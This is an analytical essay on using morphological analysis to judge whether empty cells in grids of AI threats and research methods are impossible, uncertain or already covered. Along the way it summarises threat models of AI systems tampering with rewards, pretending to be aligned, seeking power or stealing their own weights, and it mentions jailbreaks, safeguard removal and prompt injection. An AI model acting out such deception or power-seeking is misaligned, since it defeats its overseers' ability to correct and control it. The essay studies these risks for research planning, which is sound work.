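A small share of contradictory pairs can rule out most configurations. If 10% of the pairs in each of the 21 blocks were contradictory, with the contradictions spread independently, about 0.9²¹ or 11% of the configurations would survive. At 20%, fewer than 1% would survive. Ritchey's figures therefore do not imply that 90% of the cells in an ordinary two-axis grid are impossible.

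The check works best when it covers every pair of values. In *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003), a US National Research Council committee extended Zwicky's propulsion scheme to aircraft. Its five parameters had 10, 2, 3, 5 and 8 values, which gave 2,400 configurations. The committee removed combinations as it added each parameter, and ended with 204. Those 204 still include 27 in which a fuel cell releases energy by combustion, although the committee defines a fuel cell as a device that turns fuel directly into electricity. It apparently never compared the parameter that includes fuel cells with the one that includes combustion.

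Even after removing most of the combinations, the committee concluded that only a very few of the remaining ones deserved more than passing attention.

### Logical, empirical and normative inconsistency

The committee also removed combinations for different reasons. It excluded some engine cycles because they would violate physics, solar cells and lasers because they supply too little power for most aircraft, and nuclear energy because of its heavy shielding and radioactive hazards. Someone who sees only the final 204 combinations cannot tell which exclusions a better solar cell might reverse.

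Ritchey avoids this problem by recording the kind of inconsistency as well as its strength. He distinguishes three kinds:

- **Logical:** the two values contradict each other by definition. In the bomb shelter study, one possible policy was to build only in the largest cities and another was to give everyone in Sweden the same quality of shelter.
- **Empirical:** the values conflict with what people know about the world. A study of disaster planning in Kobe, Japan, marked the prevention of earthquakes as impossible, although better building can reduce the damage they do.
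- **Normative:** the combination is possible, but people judge that it should not happen. Swedish fire chiefs said they could give specialised equipment for chemical accidents to nearly every rescue service, but that it would be bad policy without training.

Normative judgements can also be ethical. In workshops for an Asian country's education ministry, participants considered whether schools should assess pupils' moral values, and for what purposes. Ritchey kept moral assessment in the model as an option even though some might find it objectionable. He thought deleting it at the start would hide a result, like suppressing a negative finding in medicine.

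Ritchey separates logical, empirical and normative inconsistencies mainly because people can disguise one kind as another, such as by presenting a moral objection as a technical impossibility or an ideological preference as evidence. The kinds also call for different responses. Removing a logical contradiction requires changing the definitions, whereas new technology may remove an empirical inconsistency, and a normative one may disappear if the people in charge change their minds. Ritchey adds optional labels for combinations that are too expensive or that need a decision from senior managers.

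The distinction would help readers of AI grids. One example is the studies of children and extremist content that Saha and colleagues considered unethical. If a grid marks the cell for these studies as impossible, readers may overlook the ethical substitutes, and if it leaves the cell blank, they may think nobody has considered the studies. Marking the cell as ruled out on normative grounds, with a short reason, would prevent both mistakes.

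### When there are only two axes

Ritchey treats an ordinary two-axis table as a small morphological model. Checking pairs instead of whole configurations saves no work in such a table, because each cell is one pair. The first row of his figures shows this, with 16 pairs and 16 configurations. In a grid of ten threats and ten methods, an X in one cell does not settle any of the other 99, so every cell needs its own judgement.

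Some of those judgements can come from existing work. If somebody has already applied a method to a threat, and the paper is in the right cell, the combination is evidently possible, so only the empty cells need checking. A grid with 100 cells and 28 blanks would need 28 decisions, which a small group could probably make in an afternoon.

People who make threat-by-method grids usually borrow the practice of crossing categories from morphological analysis, but they stop at Zwicky's third step, before evaluating the combinations in the box. An unchecked blank may be an opportunity or an impossible combination, which statisticians call a "structural zero".

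The Kobe study offers a better model because it also used a grid of threats and responses. Its rows were types of hazard, and its columns ranged from preventing the event, through reducing its consequences, to passing on the financial risk. The team put an X in cells where people could neither prevent a hazard nor make it less severe, and a question mark in cells close to that boundary so that the group would discuss them. The same marks in a grid of AI threats could help readers distinguish impossible or uncertain cells from those that are possible but empty.

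### A contradiction that a third axis reveals

Two axes can also hide a contradiction. An invented grid crosses two threats, jailbreaking a model and retraining it to remove its safeguards, with two methods, safety training before release and monitoring by the developer. All four cells look reasonable, and "monitor for people who retrain the model to remove its safeguards" sounds like a good project.

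Now add a third axis for how the user gets access to the model, either through a chat service on the developer's servers or by downloading it. This makes eight configurations. Two pairs are contradictory:

- Someone who can only chat with a model cannot retrain it.
- The developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's private machine.

After removing every configuration that contains either pair, the following kinds of access remain:

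| Threat | Safety training before release | Monitoring by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | chat, download | chat |
| Retraining to remove safeguards | download | none |

The bottom right cell is impossible, even though retraining and monitoring do not directly contradict each other. Retraining requires a downloaded model, while monitoring requires one on the developer's servers. The third axis also matters for the cell above, because even excellent papers on monitoring for jailbreaks would not help with downloaded models.

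Ritchey warns against marking an indirect conflict like this one as a direct contradiction, because the conflict can disappear when an axis gains a new value. For example, the access axis might gain a third value, a service that lets customers retrain a model on the developer's own servers. The developer could inspect the training data that customers upload, so the bottom right cell would become possible and might make a good project. An X directly between retraining and monitoring would still rule that cell out.

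With lists this short, checking pairs takes longer than examining whole configurations, because there are twelve pairs and only eight configurations. Checking pairs saves time when there are more axes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six AI risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it comes from humans, AI or both. Six of the dimensions have two values and one has three, which gives 192 possible profiles but only 96 pairs of values. Before calling an unused profile an overlooked risk, a reader would have to check, for instance, whether a harm that arises from interactions between several agents can follow a simple linear path.

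Checking pairs misses contradictions that appear only when three values are combined. For example, a research team may be able to afford any two of a large model, a long experiment and thousands of participants, but not all three. Every pair would pass the check even though the full combination is impossible. Someone therefore also has to read the configurations that survive the check.

### A morphological study of AI futures

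*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies a variation of the method to possible futures of AI. It uses 14 dimensions, including how capable AI becomes, how quickly it advances, who develops it, how countries compete and how strong international governance is. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, and the appendix defines 46 in total, although the paper gives the number as 47. Taking one condition from each dimension produces 15,116,544 possible futures.

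The researchers surveyed people in AI companies, universities, government and organisations that study extreme risks. They asked how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact. Morphological studies typically rely on one small group, but the researchers wanted a wider range of views because experts disagree so much about AI.

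They then combined the conditions in pairs and averaged the ratings. For example, human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive, moderately fast takeoff had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. They removed pairs they considered redundant or inconsistent, which left 1,120. A clustering algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores, and they used the groups to write four scenarios, ranging from slow, decentralised progress to a sudden leap by a single secretive project.

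This procedure checks consistency much less thoroughly than Ritchey's. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, so respondents were not asked whether any two could coexist. The researchers say they removed logically inconsistent pairs, but their example is a condition paired with itself. They also looked for correlations between the ratings, but two conditions can receive similar ratings and still be incompatible.

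Averaging likelihoods can even rank a contradictory combination above a coherent one. The study defines "low capability" as AI improving only marginally on current systems, and a "fast takeoff" as AI going from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. These cannot both happen, yet their likelihoods, 0.27 and 0.45, average 0.36. Low capability with a slow takeoff is coherent but averages 0.30.

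The final count is also puzzling, because Ritchey's formula gives only 981 pairs across different dimensions for the 46 conditions, fewer than the 1,120 that supposedly survived. Including pairs within the same dimension raises the total to only 1,035, so the 1,120 probably include duplicates. The scenarios may still be useful for planning, since the researchers wanted to explore a range of futures and did not claim to predict one. But the study does not show which of the 15 million combinations are possible.

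### Objections to the method

A morphological box contains only what its makers put into it. *Morphological Analysis*, a handbook entry from the University of Udine, warns that weak thinking behind the box will produce weak results. Ritchey agrees that the output can be no better than the input, but argues that checking values for compatibility exposes bad categories. A group cannot decide whether two values are compatible until it agrees on what they mean. The group can merge neighbouring values that receive the same marks throughout, and split a value that is too broad to judge.

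This reply is convincing for vague categories but less so for missing ones. The check does sometimes reveal a missing parameter. For example, a specialist asked whether a developer can monitor for retraining would probably say that it depends on where the retraining happens, and so realize that the grid needs an axis for access. But specialists can answer every question about the existing rows without thinking of a threat that was left out.

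Some critics would remove overlapping or contradictory parameters before building the box. Ritchey thinks this misunderstands policy problems. In the bomb shelter model, one parameter came from an economic and technical study and the other from a government programme. The contradiction between them was a real conflict that the planners needed to see.

The method also depends heavily on the panel. Ritchey recommends an outside facilitator with no stake in the result, and wants the group to write down its reasons unless they are obvious, because someone may later ask why a pair is impossible or ask for an example of a pair marked as possible. In 1998 Ritchey also described plans to give identical boxes to different groups and compare their answers. This would show how much the result depends on who is on the panel, though several groups could still share the same mistaken assumption. For example,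 engineers who assumed that jets burn fuel in air might all have marked Zwicky's underwater engine as impossible, and they could have written down a sensible reason.

According to Ritchey, beginners tend to rule out too much because they look for incompatibilities in every block of the matrix. Álvarez and Ritchey say the group must discard impossible combinations while staying open to strange ones, two tasks that seem to conflict. One mistaken X can remove thousands of good configurations from a seven-parameter box. In a grid of threats and methods it removes only one cell, but that cell could be a real gap, and the X discourages people from looking at it again. A group that is unsure should use a K or a question mark and give its reason.

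## When does an empty cell mark an impossible combination?

People usually mark a cell as impossible for one of three reasons. The row and column definitions may exclude each other, the method may need something that the threat takes away, or the lifecycle stage may come before the thing at risk exists. All three can be valid, but they are easy to apply too widely.

### Definitions that exclude each other

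Suppose a grid sorts harms by whether anyone intended them, and one of its methods is deterring malicious users with the threat of prosecution. We can tell without an experiment that the cell for deterrence and unintended harm must stay empty. If a chatbot mistakenly gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug, for example, there is no malicious user to deter.

A small change of wording can make the combination possible. If the column were called "legal penalties", it would include penalties for careless developers, and researchers could study whether those penalties reduce mistakes about drugs. Anyone who rules out a cell by definition should therefore write down the definitions.

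Even experts can misjudge whether a combination is impossible. Junker (2007), in *Zero Cells*, a statistics lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of an insurance study that asks whether people have a driving licence and whether they have had one suspended. Junker considers it clearly impossible to answer yes to both, but a driver whose suspension has ended could do so truthfully. The combination is impossible only if the second question is about a suspension still in force.

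### Methods that need what the threat removes

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who breaks into the automated system that a company uses to test and release its models. The attacker can insert a poisoned model, alter the records to show that it passed its tests, switch off its output filters, and suppress the alerts that would warn the defenders.

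An X would be reasonable but too broad in the cell where this threat meets automatic alerts. Only alerts that depend on the channel the attacker has closed are impossible, and the company could run its alerts on a separate machine that the attacker cannot reach. A note such as "needs a channel the attacker does not control" would be more useful than an X, because an engineer could learn from it what to build.

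Sometimes researchers can apply a method to a threat, but the results seem worthless. For example, they can ask a model about its aims, but a deceptive model may not answer honestly. The cell for that combination looks hopeless, although researchers could still do the work.

### Stages that come too early

Nobody can measure how often a model invents facts before the model exists. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, encountered this limit at IBM while designing questionnaires to help companies spot the risks of a planned AI system. A panel of five researchers worked out when a company would know enough to identify each of five risks, and arrived at three stages: defining the use, obtaining a model, and adapting it to the use. Piorkowski and colleagues write that it makes no sense to identify a model's risks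 before anyone has selected the model.

They also make an exception for planned uses that require people to enter personal information, where the company can foresee some privacy risks before it chooses a model. One of their examples is a chatbot for a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project owner can flag the risk of prompt injection, in which a user's input manipulates the model into unintended behaviour, just from knowing that strangers will type into the chatbot. So at an early stage people cannot measure a risk in the finished system, but they may be able to predict or prevent it.

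The stages also repeat. Batzolis and colleagues include a feedback loop in their lifecycle because developers collect feedback from users of a released model and train later models on it. Hostile users can plant harmful examples in that feedback. A company's first model is already in use when the company gathers data for its second, so an X based on the order of the stages may hold only for the first model.

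### Impossible for now

Some combinations are impossible only with the systems that exist at the time, and can become possible when systems change, even if the cell's definitions stay the same. A model that can only return text has no permissions to restrict, so a grid made for such models would have nothing to record under permission control. AI agents can use other software, and attackers can get them to combine several permitted actions in sequence to produce a forbidden result. Batzolis and colleagues now give agents' permissions a separate lifecycle stage.

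*Testing the fit of relational models* (Klimova and Rudas, 2016) distinguishes a cell that is logically empty from one that is empty only in the population that supplied the data. Its example of a logically empty cell comes from a study of calves exposed twice to pneumonia. No calf in any herd can have a second infection without a first. By contrast, a cell for agents' permissions in a grid of text-only models is empty only in that population, and later models can fill it.

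People who make grids could therefore add a date and a condition to such an X, for example "2020: impossible while models cannot use other software". A later reader would see at once that the condition no longer holds.

### How other fields sort their blanks

Statisticians contrast structural zeros with sampling zeros, which are cells that could contain something but are empty in the data at hand. Junker's criterion is that a sampling zero would eventually fill if the sample grew. A ten-question true/false test has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer patterns, so a class of 30 students must leave at least 994 of them empty, even though any student could have produced any of those patterns.

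According to Junker, a structural zero can come from the nature of the things in the table or from the method of observation. In a survey that asks people which of two colas they prefer, nobody can prefer Cola A to Cola A, so it makes no sense to estimate how many do.

In a count of wild animals, by contrast, a cell can be empty even though the animals that belong in it exist. Suppose researchers catch animals on two occasions, with 11 caught both times, 34 only the first time and 43 only the second time. The cell for animals caught neither time has to be empty, because the researchers never saw them. If being caught once doesn't change an animal's chance of being caught again, the estimate for that cell is 34 × 43 / 11, or about 133. That is more than the 88 animals the researchers caught, though the standard error is large, at about 50.

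Research grids have both kinds of structural zero. No paper can report on deterring a malicious user when the threat, by definition, involves none. A survey restricted to published papers cannot record unpublished work, though there may be plenty of it. Junker recommends marking a structural zero with a dash instead of a 0, so that readers do not mistake it for a count.

Statisticians pay less attention to why a combination is impossible, since their models treat all such cells alike. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) gives as examples a dead patient with a pulse, a son older than his biological father, and a child under five with a doctorate. The first two are logical contradictions, but the third has just never happened, so Ritchey would mark it as an empirical inconsistency.

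Ignoring structural zeros, the cells for impossible combinations, can badly distort an estimate. According to *Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling* (2024), they often make up more than 90 to 95% of the possible cells in real datasets. A model that gives each of them a tiny probability can therefore give them a large total probability. A funder could make a similar error. One who guesses that 5% of 1,000 blank cells hold good projects would expect 50 projects, but if 900 of the cells are impossible and the 5% applies only to the other 100, there are five. The share of impossible cells is probably much lower in a two-axis grid, because the datasets in the paper have many variables.

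*Algebraic Bayesian analysis of contingency tables with possibly zero-probability cells* adds a category for cells whose emptiness fits either explanation, much like the question marks in the Kobe grid.

Sociologists have worked on this problem since the 1930s. Lazarsfeld's *Some Remarks on the Typological Procedures in Social Research* examined methods that teachers had passed to pupils with little review of their logic. Lazarsfeld and Allen Barton later used the term "property space" for the set of all combinations of some attributes. They reduced a property space partly by removing combinations that do not occur, or that occur too rarely to deserve their own category. This is sensible when the goal is a short list of types of people, but it would be a mistake in a search for neglected research, because the search is for those rare combinations.

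Qualitative comparative analysis, a method for comparing cases such as countries, comes closer to what a grid-maker needs. The researcher lists several conditions that each country either meets or does not, and gives each combination of conditions a row in a table. Five conditions make 2⁵ = 32 rows, so a study of 12 countries leaves at least 20 rows empty. These empty rows are called remainders, and the textbook chapter *Pseudo-counterfactual analysis* marks their outcome with a question mark.

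Researchers often assume an outcome for some remainders to reach a simpler conclusion. If no country happens to have a combination, they can at least argue about what would happen in a country that did. But suppose the conditions include having a written constitution and having one that protects the press. No country could meet the second condition without the first, so any assumed outcome for that row would be meaningless. *Set-Theoretic Methods for the Social Sciences*, Schneider and Wagemann's guide to the method, treats impossible remainders as a separate category.

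Chemical engineers use a more practical test in a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the design of a plant one section at a time, crossing guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow, temperature and pressure. A pair stays in the study only if somebody can say what it would mean in that plant. "Reverse flow" could mean that liquid runs back up a pipe into the wrong tank, so the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards. "Reverse temperature" does not describe anything that could happen in the pipe, so the team drops it.

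### Fourteen blanks in a test of language models

AI researchers have occasionally explained their own blanks. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models, all of them now long out of date, on 16 core tasks. They wanted to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on every task "to the extent possible". Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Seven measures on 16 tasks make 112 pairs, and the team measured 98 of them. The other 14 fall into two blocks:

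| Tasks | Measures left out | Blank pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets of multiple-choice questions | Bias, toxicity | 8 |
| Two sets of news articles to summarise | Calibration, robustness, fairness | 6 |

Liang and colleagues explain that most of the 14 pairs are not well defined. The team scored bias and toxicity on text that a model writes, and a model that picks an answer from a list writes no text. These eight blanks mark impossible combinations only because of how the team ran the test. If the team had also asked each model to explain its answer, there would have been text to score.

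The team doubted that the measurements would be valid for the summaries. Its robustness test made small changes to the input, such as adding typos, and it is hard to specify in general how the ideal summary should change. Someone could do useful research on that problem. The matrix marks all 14 pairs with the same N, so readers need the explanation to tell which blanks a better method could fill.

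Broad columns can also hide blanks. The robustness column combines two tests: one checks that a model's answer stays the same after a harmless change to the input, and the other checks that the answer changes when the meaning does. The second test relied on specially written examples, which were available for only two of the 16 tasks. Twelve of the other 14 still count as covered for robustness because the team ran the first test on them.

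The team left other measures out of the columns entirely. It excluded interpretability because studying it generally requires more than sending a model prompts and reading the answers, and the team wanted measures it could apply to every model. It excluded privacy because assessing it requires knowing how developers made the model. Both exclusions resulted from limited access, so an evaluator with more access could reverse them.

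Liang and colleagues also filled in a different grid, of models against tasks. Earlier researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the 16 tasks, or about 86 of the 480 model-task pairs. The team raised the figure to 96.0% and attributed the remaining gaps to technical problems with particular models. Almost all the earlier blanks therefore marked combinations that could be tested.

### Which AI risks can a rule address during data collection?

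The MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, have mapped AI laws, standards and similar documents. The April 2026 version covers more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A language model rated each document's coverage of 24 risks and six lifecycle stages, from planning to operation and monitoring. The researchers chose the model through a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents.

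Risks came up most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring, rather than with data collection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls this a "post-hoc framing" of risk and suggests that governments pay more attention to risks while developers are collecting data. This advice is useful only if the thin cells could hold sensible rules. Many of them could, as these examples suggest:

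| Risk | Possible rule during data collection |
|---|---|
| Leaks of private information | Remove personal details or obtain consent |
| Unequal performance across groups | Check that the data represent the people the system will serve |
| Help with making weapons | Remove detailed instructions |
| Worse jobs | Set minimum pay for people who label data |
| Harmful interactions between AI agents | None obvious, since the agents do not exist yet |
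| Mistreatment of AI systems | None obvious, since there is no system yet |
| Failure of governance | None specific to this stage |

Some such rules already exist. Batzolis and colleagues assign two provisions of the EU's AI Act to the data stage. Article 10 covers data quality and governance, and part of Article 53 requires a summary of the data used to train general-purpose models.

The bottom row differs from the two above it because governance can fail at any time and no single stage is the natural place to prevent it. Piorkowski and colleagues warn that some risks, such as those involving governance, compliance, and effects on jobs, communities and the environment, do not map to a stage or to a part of an AI system. Their warning is right for governance but too broad for jobs, since some of the affected jobs consist of labelling data.

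If some data-collection cells are impossible, the total for that stage will be lower even if lawmakers neglect nothing. Suppose all 24 risks can arise during deployment, but rules during data collection make sense for only 14. If lawmakers wrote ten documents for every possible cell, deployment would have 240 entries and data collection 140. A fair comparison would use the average per possible cell, or compare the same risks in both columns.

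This argument can explain a low total for a stage but not a low count in a single cell, because one genuine rule in a cell shows that the combination is possible. Some entries may not be genuine, however, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tended to overestimate the coverage of documents that contained governance language.

Batzolis and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to the initiative's in a different way. They assigned 33 provisions from the AI Act and two other frameworks to parts of the lifecycle, and only 11 fell under data and model development. The other 22 include rules on incident reporting and human oversight, which mostly apply only once a system is in use, so this comparison has the same weakness. Their stronger argument, which doesn't depend on counting, is that developers make choices about data and training early, the choices are hard to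 reverse, and no outside body checks them. If that is correct, more rules at the data stage could be worthwhile even if that stage already had its fair share.

The map's scope also creates structural zeros that result from the method of observation. The map uses a CSET archive that typically excludes general laws, even those that affect AI. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note this exclusion in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a study of 684 US federal documents from the archive. A general privacy law could restrict what data developers collect without appearing in the map.

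Hung and colleagues' study also shows what can happen when a blank is used in a formula. They rescaled experts' 1-to-5 ratings of how vulnerable each economic sector is to each risk so that the ratings ran from 0 to 1. They then subtracted from each rating the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. A large positive result means the sector gets little attention relative to its vulnerability.

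There were no documents on the welfare and rights of AI systems. The share is therefore zero out of zero, which is undefined, but the calculation treats it as zero coverage. A sector with a rating of 4 gets a shortfall of (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75, the largest its rating allows. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that this raises every sector's overall score and can change the ranking, and they also report results without that risk. A dash would have been the right entry, even though a law on the treatment of AI systems is possible.

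### Describing the missing work

The simplest way to check whether an empty cell marks a possible combination is to describe a study that would belong there. The description should include what the researchers would do, what they would measure, and what result would count against the method. In a grid of laws, it should cover who would have to do what, and what would count as a breach.

By this test, the cell for questioning deceptive models is a possible combination. Researchers could train a model to pursue a secret aim and hide it, then question it in several ways and measure how often it admits the aim. If it never does, the method has failed on that model. The result might not carry over to a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it, but the study is coherent. Nobody can design such a study for deterrence and unintended harm, because every attempt either brings in a malicious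 user or replaces deterrence with something else.

If someone can describe a coherent study that would fill an empty cell, the combination is not a contradiction, though the study may still be too expensive or technically out of reach. Failure to describe one is weaker evidence, because the people trying may not know the method well enough. Someone who works with the method should therefore try before anyone marks the cell as impossible.

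The description can also turn out to fit a neighbouring cell instead. One example is the cell for overreliance, where users trust a system more than they should, during data collection. Users cannot rely on a system that has not been built, but researchers could train one chatbot on ordinary answers and another on answers that admit uncertainty, then measure how often users of each accept a wrong answer. The researchers would intervene during data collection but measure the effect once people are using the chatbots. The study therefore fills the data-collection cell if the columns record the stage of the intervention, but leaves it blank if they record the stage of the measurement, so the grid needs a stated rule for which stage counts.

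## When is an empty cell already covered by work filed elsewhere?

If researchers ran the chatbot study on overreliance, it would belong in two cells. A grid that recorded only one lifecycle stage per study would leave one of them blank, even though the study covering that combination was filed one column away. A funder who paid to fill the blank could end up paying for much the same study twice.

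Some of these blanks appear because a method works against several threats. A cap on how much data can leave a company's servers slows the theft of a large model, whether the thief is a spy, an employee or the model itself. If the engineers who tested the cap wrote only about spies, a grid could have blanks for the other two.

A blank can also appear because one threat is a special case of another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. This includes scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and models that have merely learned an "instinctive" bias. In a grid with separate rows for misalignment and scheming, a method that worked against every form of misalignment would cover the scheming row too. A method that works against scheming may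 not cover the misalignment row, because exposing secret plans may do nothing about a bias that involves no plan.

Finally, a cell can be empty because each paper gets only one label. Strauss and colleagues were missing papers on sycophancy, for example, because their language model had filed them under alignment. Letting a paper take several labels, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did, removes many of these blanks. But one paper can then fill several cells, so a row can seem to have more papers than it does.

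### The transfer test

In many of these cases, we can tell whether an empty cell is already covered by asking whether a result from the filled cell would hold there without new assumptions or experiments. This requires listing what the original result depends on and checking whether each of those things is still true in the empty cell.

A grid might have one row for specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the objective its designers gave it, and another for goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the second term for a system that competently pursues a goal that worked well in training but leads to bad results in new situations. They stress that this can happen even when the designers specified the objective correctly.

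Access control passes the test. Suppose researchers train an office agent on a flawed reward, so that it tries to alter the payroll records, and show that it fails because the payroll server rejects every request from its account. The result depends on the server checking accounts properly and the agent having no other way in, not on why the agent wants to alter the records. An equally capable agent that learned the same aim through goal misgeneralisation would also be refused, so a blank in that row would be no reason to repeat the study. Shah, Irpan and colleagues reason similarly when they treat the AI as an untrusted insider and recommend security measures that limit harm "even if the model is misaligned".

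They recommend monitoring for the same purpose, but a monitor might not pass. If engineers tuned it on records of agents exploiting flawed rewards, it could miss an agent that behaves differently because its goal went wrong for another reason. Researchers would have to test the monitor on such agents to find out.

Writing a better reward fails the test. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a well-known experiment to explain why. Researchers trained an agent in a video game and rewarded it if and only if it collected a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A paper on repairing flawed rewards doesn't cover this case, because the reward was already correct. Varying the coin's position during training would be more promising, but that is a different method and needs its own evidence.

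Results about one AI agent often don't hold for several agents interacting. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In their setup, American drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle and Indian drivers pull to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31. Either driver could have done perfectly in a test among drivers from its own country, where everyone would follow the same rule. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims more generally that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents.

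The same test applies to someone who claims that a defence does not transfer, for instance between the layers of an AI system. They should be able to name the assumption that no longer holds.

### A grid designed to avoid false blanks

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, dealt with general work by changing the shape of their grid. They catalogue technical problems whose solution would help people govern AI. The rows are capacities, such as being able to verify a developer's claims, and the columns are targets, the parts of an AI system to which someone can apply a capacity. The core of the grid has four of each, and every cell contains at least one problem. These are examples:

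| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Identify problematic data | Classify what a computer is working on | Evaluate models reliably | Evaluate effects on society |
| Access | Let outsiders study datasets while protecting privacy | Provide researchers with computing power | Let outsiders study models | Give access to records of use |
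| Verification | Verify what data a developer used | Verify where chips are | Verify a model's properties | Verify that AI generated some content |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Make hardware resist tampering | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks on a model in use |

Two more capacities span all four targets: operationalisation, which means turning principles and laws into concrete procedures or standards, and ecosystem monitoring, which means tracking how AI and its effects are developing. Reuel and colleagues gave each a single wide cell instead of four narrow ones. Operationalisation contains only two problem areas, so if they had divided its row by target and filed each area once, at least two of the four cells would have been blank. A reader might then have concluded that rules about computing hardware don't need to be turned into standards.

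They also explain that they left out organisational processes as a target, because most of the difficulties there are not technical, and filed the technical ones under the nearest target. For example, respecting creators who opt out of AI training depends on finding their work in a dataset, so it appears under data.

A wide cell can prevent a false blank, but it can also hide a real one in a column it spans. For example, the second problem area under operationalisation is "deployment corrections", which, judging by its name, concerns deployment much more than data. Anyone who files work in a wide cell should therefore be ready to apply the transfer test to each column it spans.

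Reuel and colleagues also list open problems, so each of the 16 full cells shows that they could think of work to do, whereas a full cell in an evidence map shows that someone has done work. They state that each capacity can apply to each target and organised the paper around the resulting pairs, so a full grid is unsurprising. Their design shows how to arrange general work, but not which cells researchers neglect.

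### DeepMind's table of threat models

Google DeepMind's safety team built a smaller grid in 2022, after reviewing accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The team hoped a clearer picture of the threats would help researchers think of projects and choose between them. The grid crosses the technical cause of the misalignment with the path to catastrophe, and two of its six cells contain only a question mark.

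The columns are specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation, and both together. The team defines an account as involving specification gaming if the system receives bad feedback on its training data. Feedback is good only if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. An account involves goal misgeneralisation if the system stays capable on inputs unlike its training data but pursues the wrong goal there.

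One row is for misaligned power-seeking, in which a system with unintended goals seeks power to help achieve them. The other is for the interaction of multiple systems. The team expected every realistic scenario to include many AI systems, so an account belongs in this row only if the catastrophe comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop or replace.

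The companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, summarises ten accounts:

- Cohen and colleagues describe an AI that discovers its reward comes from a sensor and tampers with the sensor.
- Soares expects a system's capabilities to extend to new fields while the techniques that kept it aligned stop working.
- Hubinger argues that training is likely to produce models that only pretend to be aligned.
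- Carlsmith, Cotra, Ngo and Shah each explain how advanced systems could come to seek power, through a mixture of both technical causes.
- Christiano tells two stories. In the first, AI pursues easily measured goals so effectively that human values gradually stop shaping society. In the second, AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake.
- Critch describes companies that automate one kind of job after another because those that refuse go out of business. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

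The team sorted them as follows:

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano's second story, Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of multiple systems | Critch, Christiano's first story | ? | ? |

The team called the question marks potential gaps and said it would be interesting to see threat models that fill them. Its own remarks weaken even this modest claim. The team had not analysed the many-systems case very much, so the question marks are weak evidence of what other people had written. It also mentioned that such scenarios can have other technical causes, for which the table has no column. Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment is a small example of such a cause. Both models had learned their own country's rule and were trying to clear the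 road, but they failed because the rules clashed.

The team also noted that the five accounts in the middle column would still hold if one of the two causes were absent, so by the transfer test they cover the cells on either side. If Cohen, Soares and Hubinger had written nothing, the table would have had two more blanks, but the five accounts would already have covered both combinations.

The same check gives a mixed result in the row below. Critch's story hardly depends on how the companies' AI systems came to pursue production above everything else. It is meant to reach the same outcome whichever companies take part and whichever jobs they automate first, because competition pushes them all in the same direction. Someone could therefore replace the flawed objectives with misgeneralised ones and keep the rest. That replacement would not work in Christiano's first story, which starts from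 people's inability to measure what they care about. If developers could give perfect feedback, they would not need the easily measured substitutes that cause the trouble.

Christiano's second story may already belong in one of the blank cells. It involves both technical causes, and it ends with one AI system doing something catastrophic during a crisis. This puts other systems in an unfamiliar situation, and they fail too, at a time when people rely on them too much to switch them off. That is close to the team's description of the many-systems path. The team listed the story only once in the table, under power-seeking, which is also correct.

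Christiano's first story could easily have gone in a different cell too. His later comments suggest that he imagined power-seeking in it, but the team analysed a version without power-seeking, partly because that version differed most from the other accounts. If the team had followed his comments, only Critch's work would have been in the bottom row.

The columns are just as uncertain. The team acknowledged as a drawback that a single piece of bad feedback among a huge number of good ones is enough to make a case specification gaming. It was unsure whether Soares's account involves specification gaming as well. Cohen and colleagues' account is about tampering with rewards, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation. With ten accounts in six cells, moving one or two changes which cells are blank.

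### What researchers have written since

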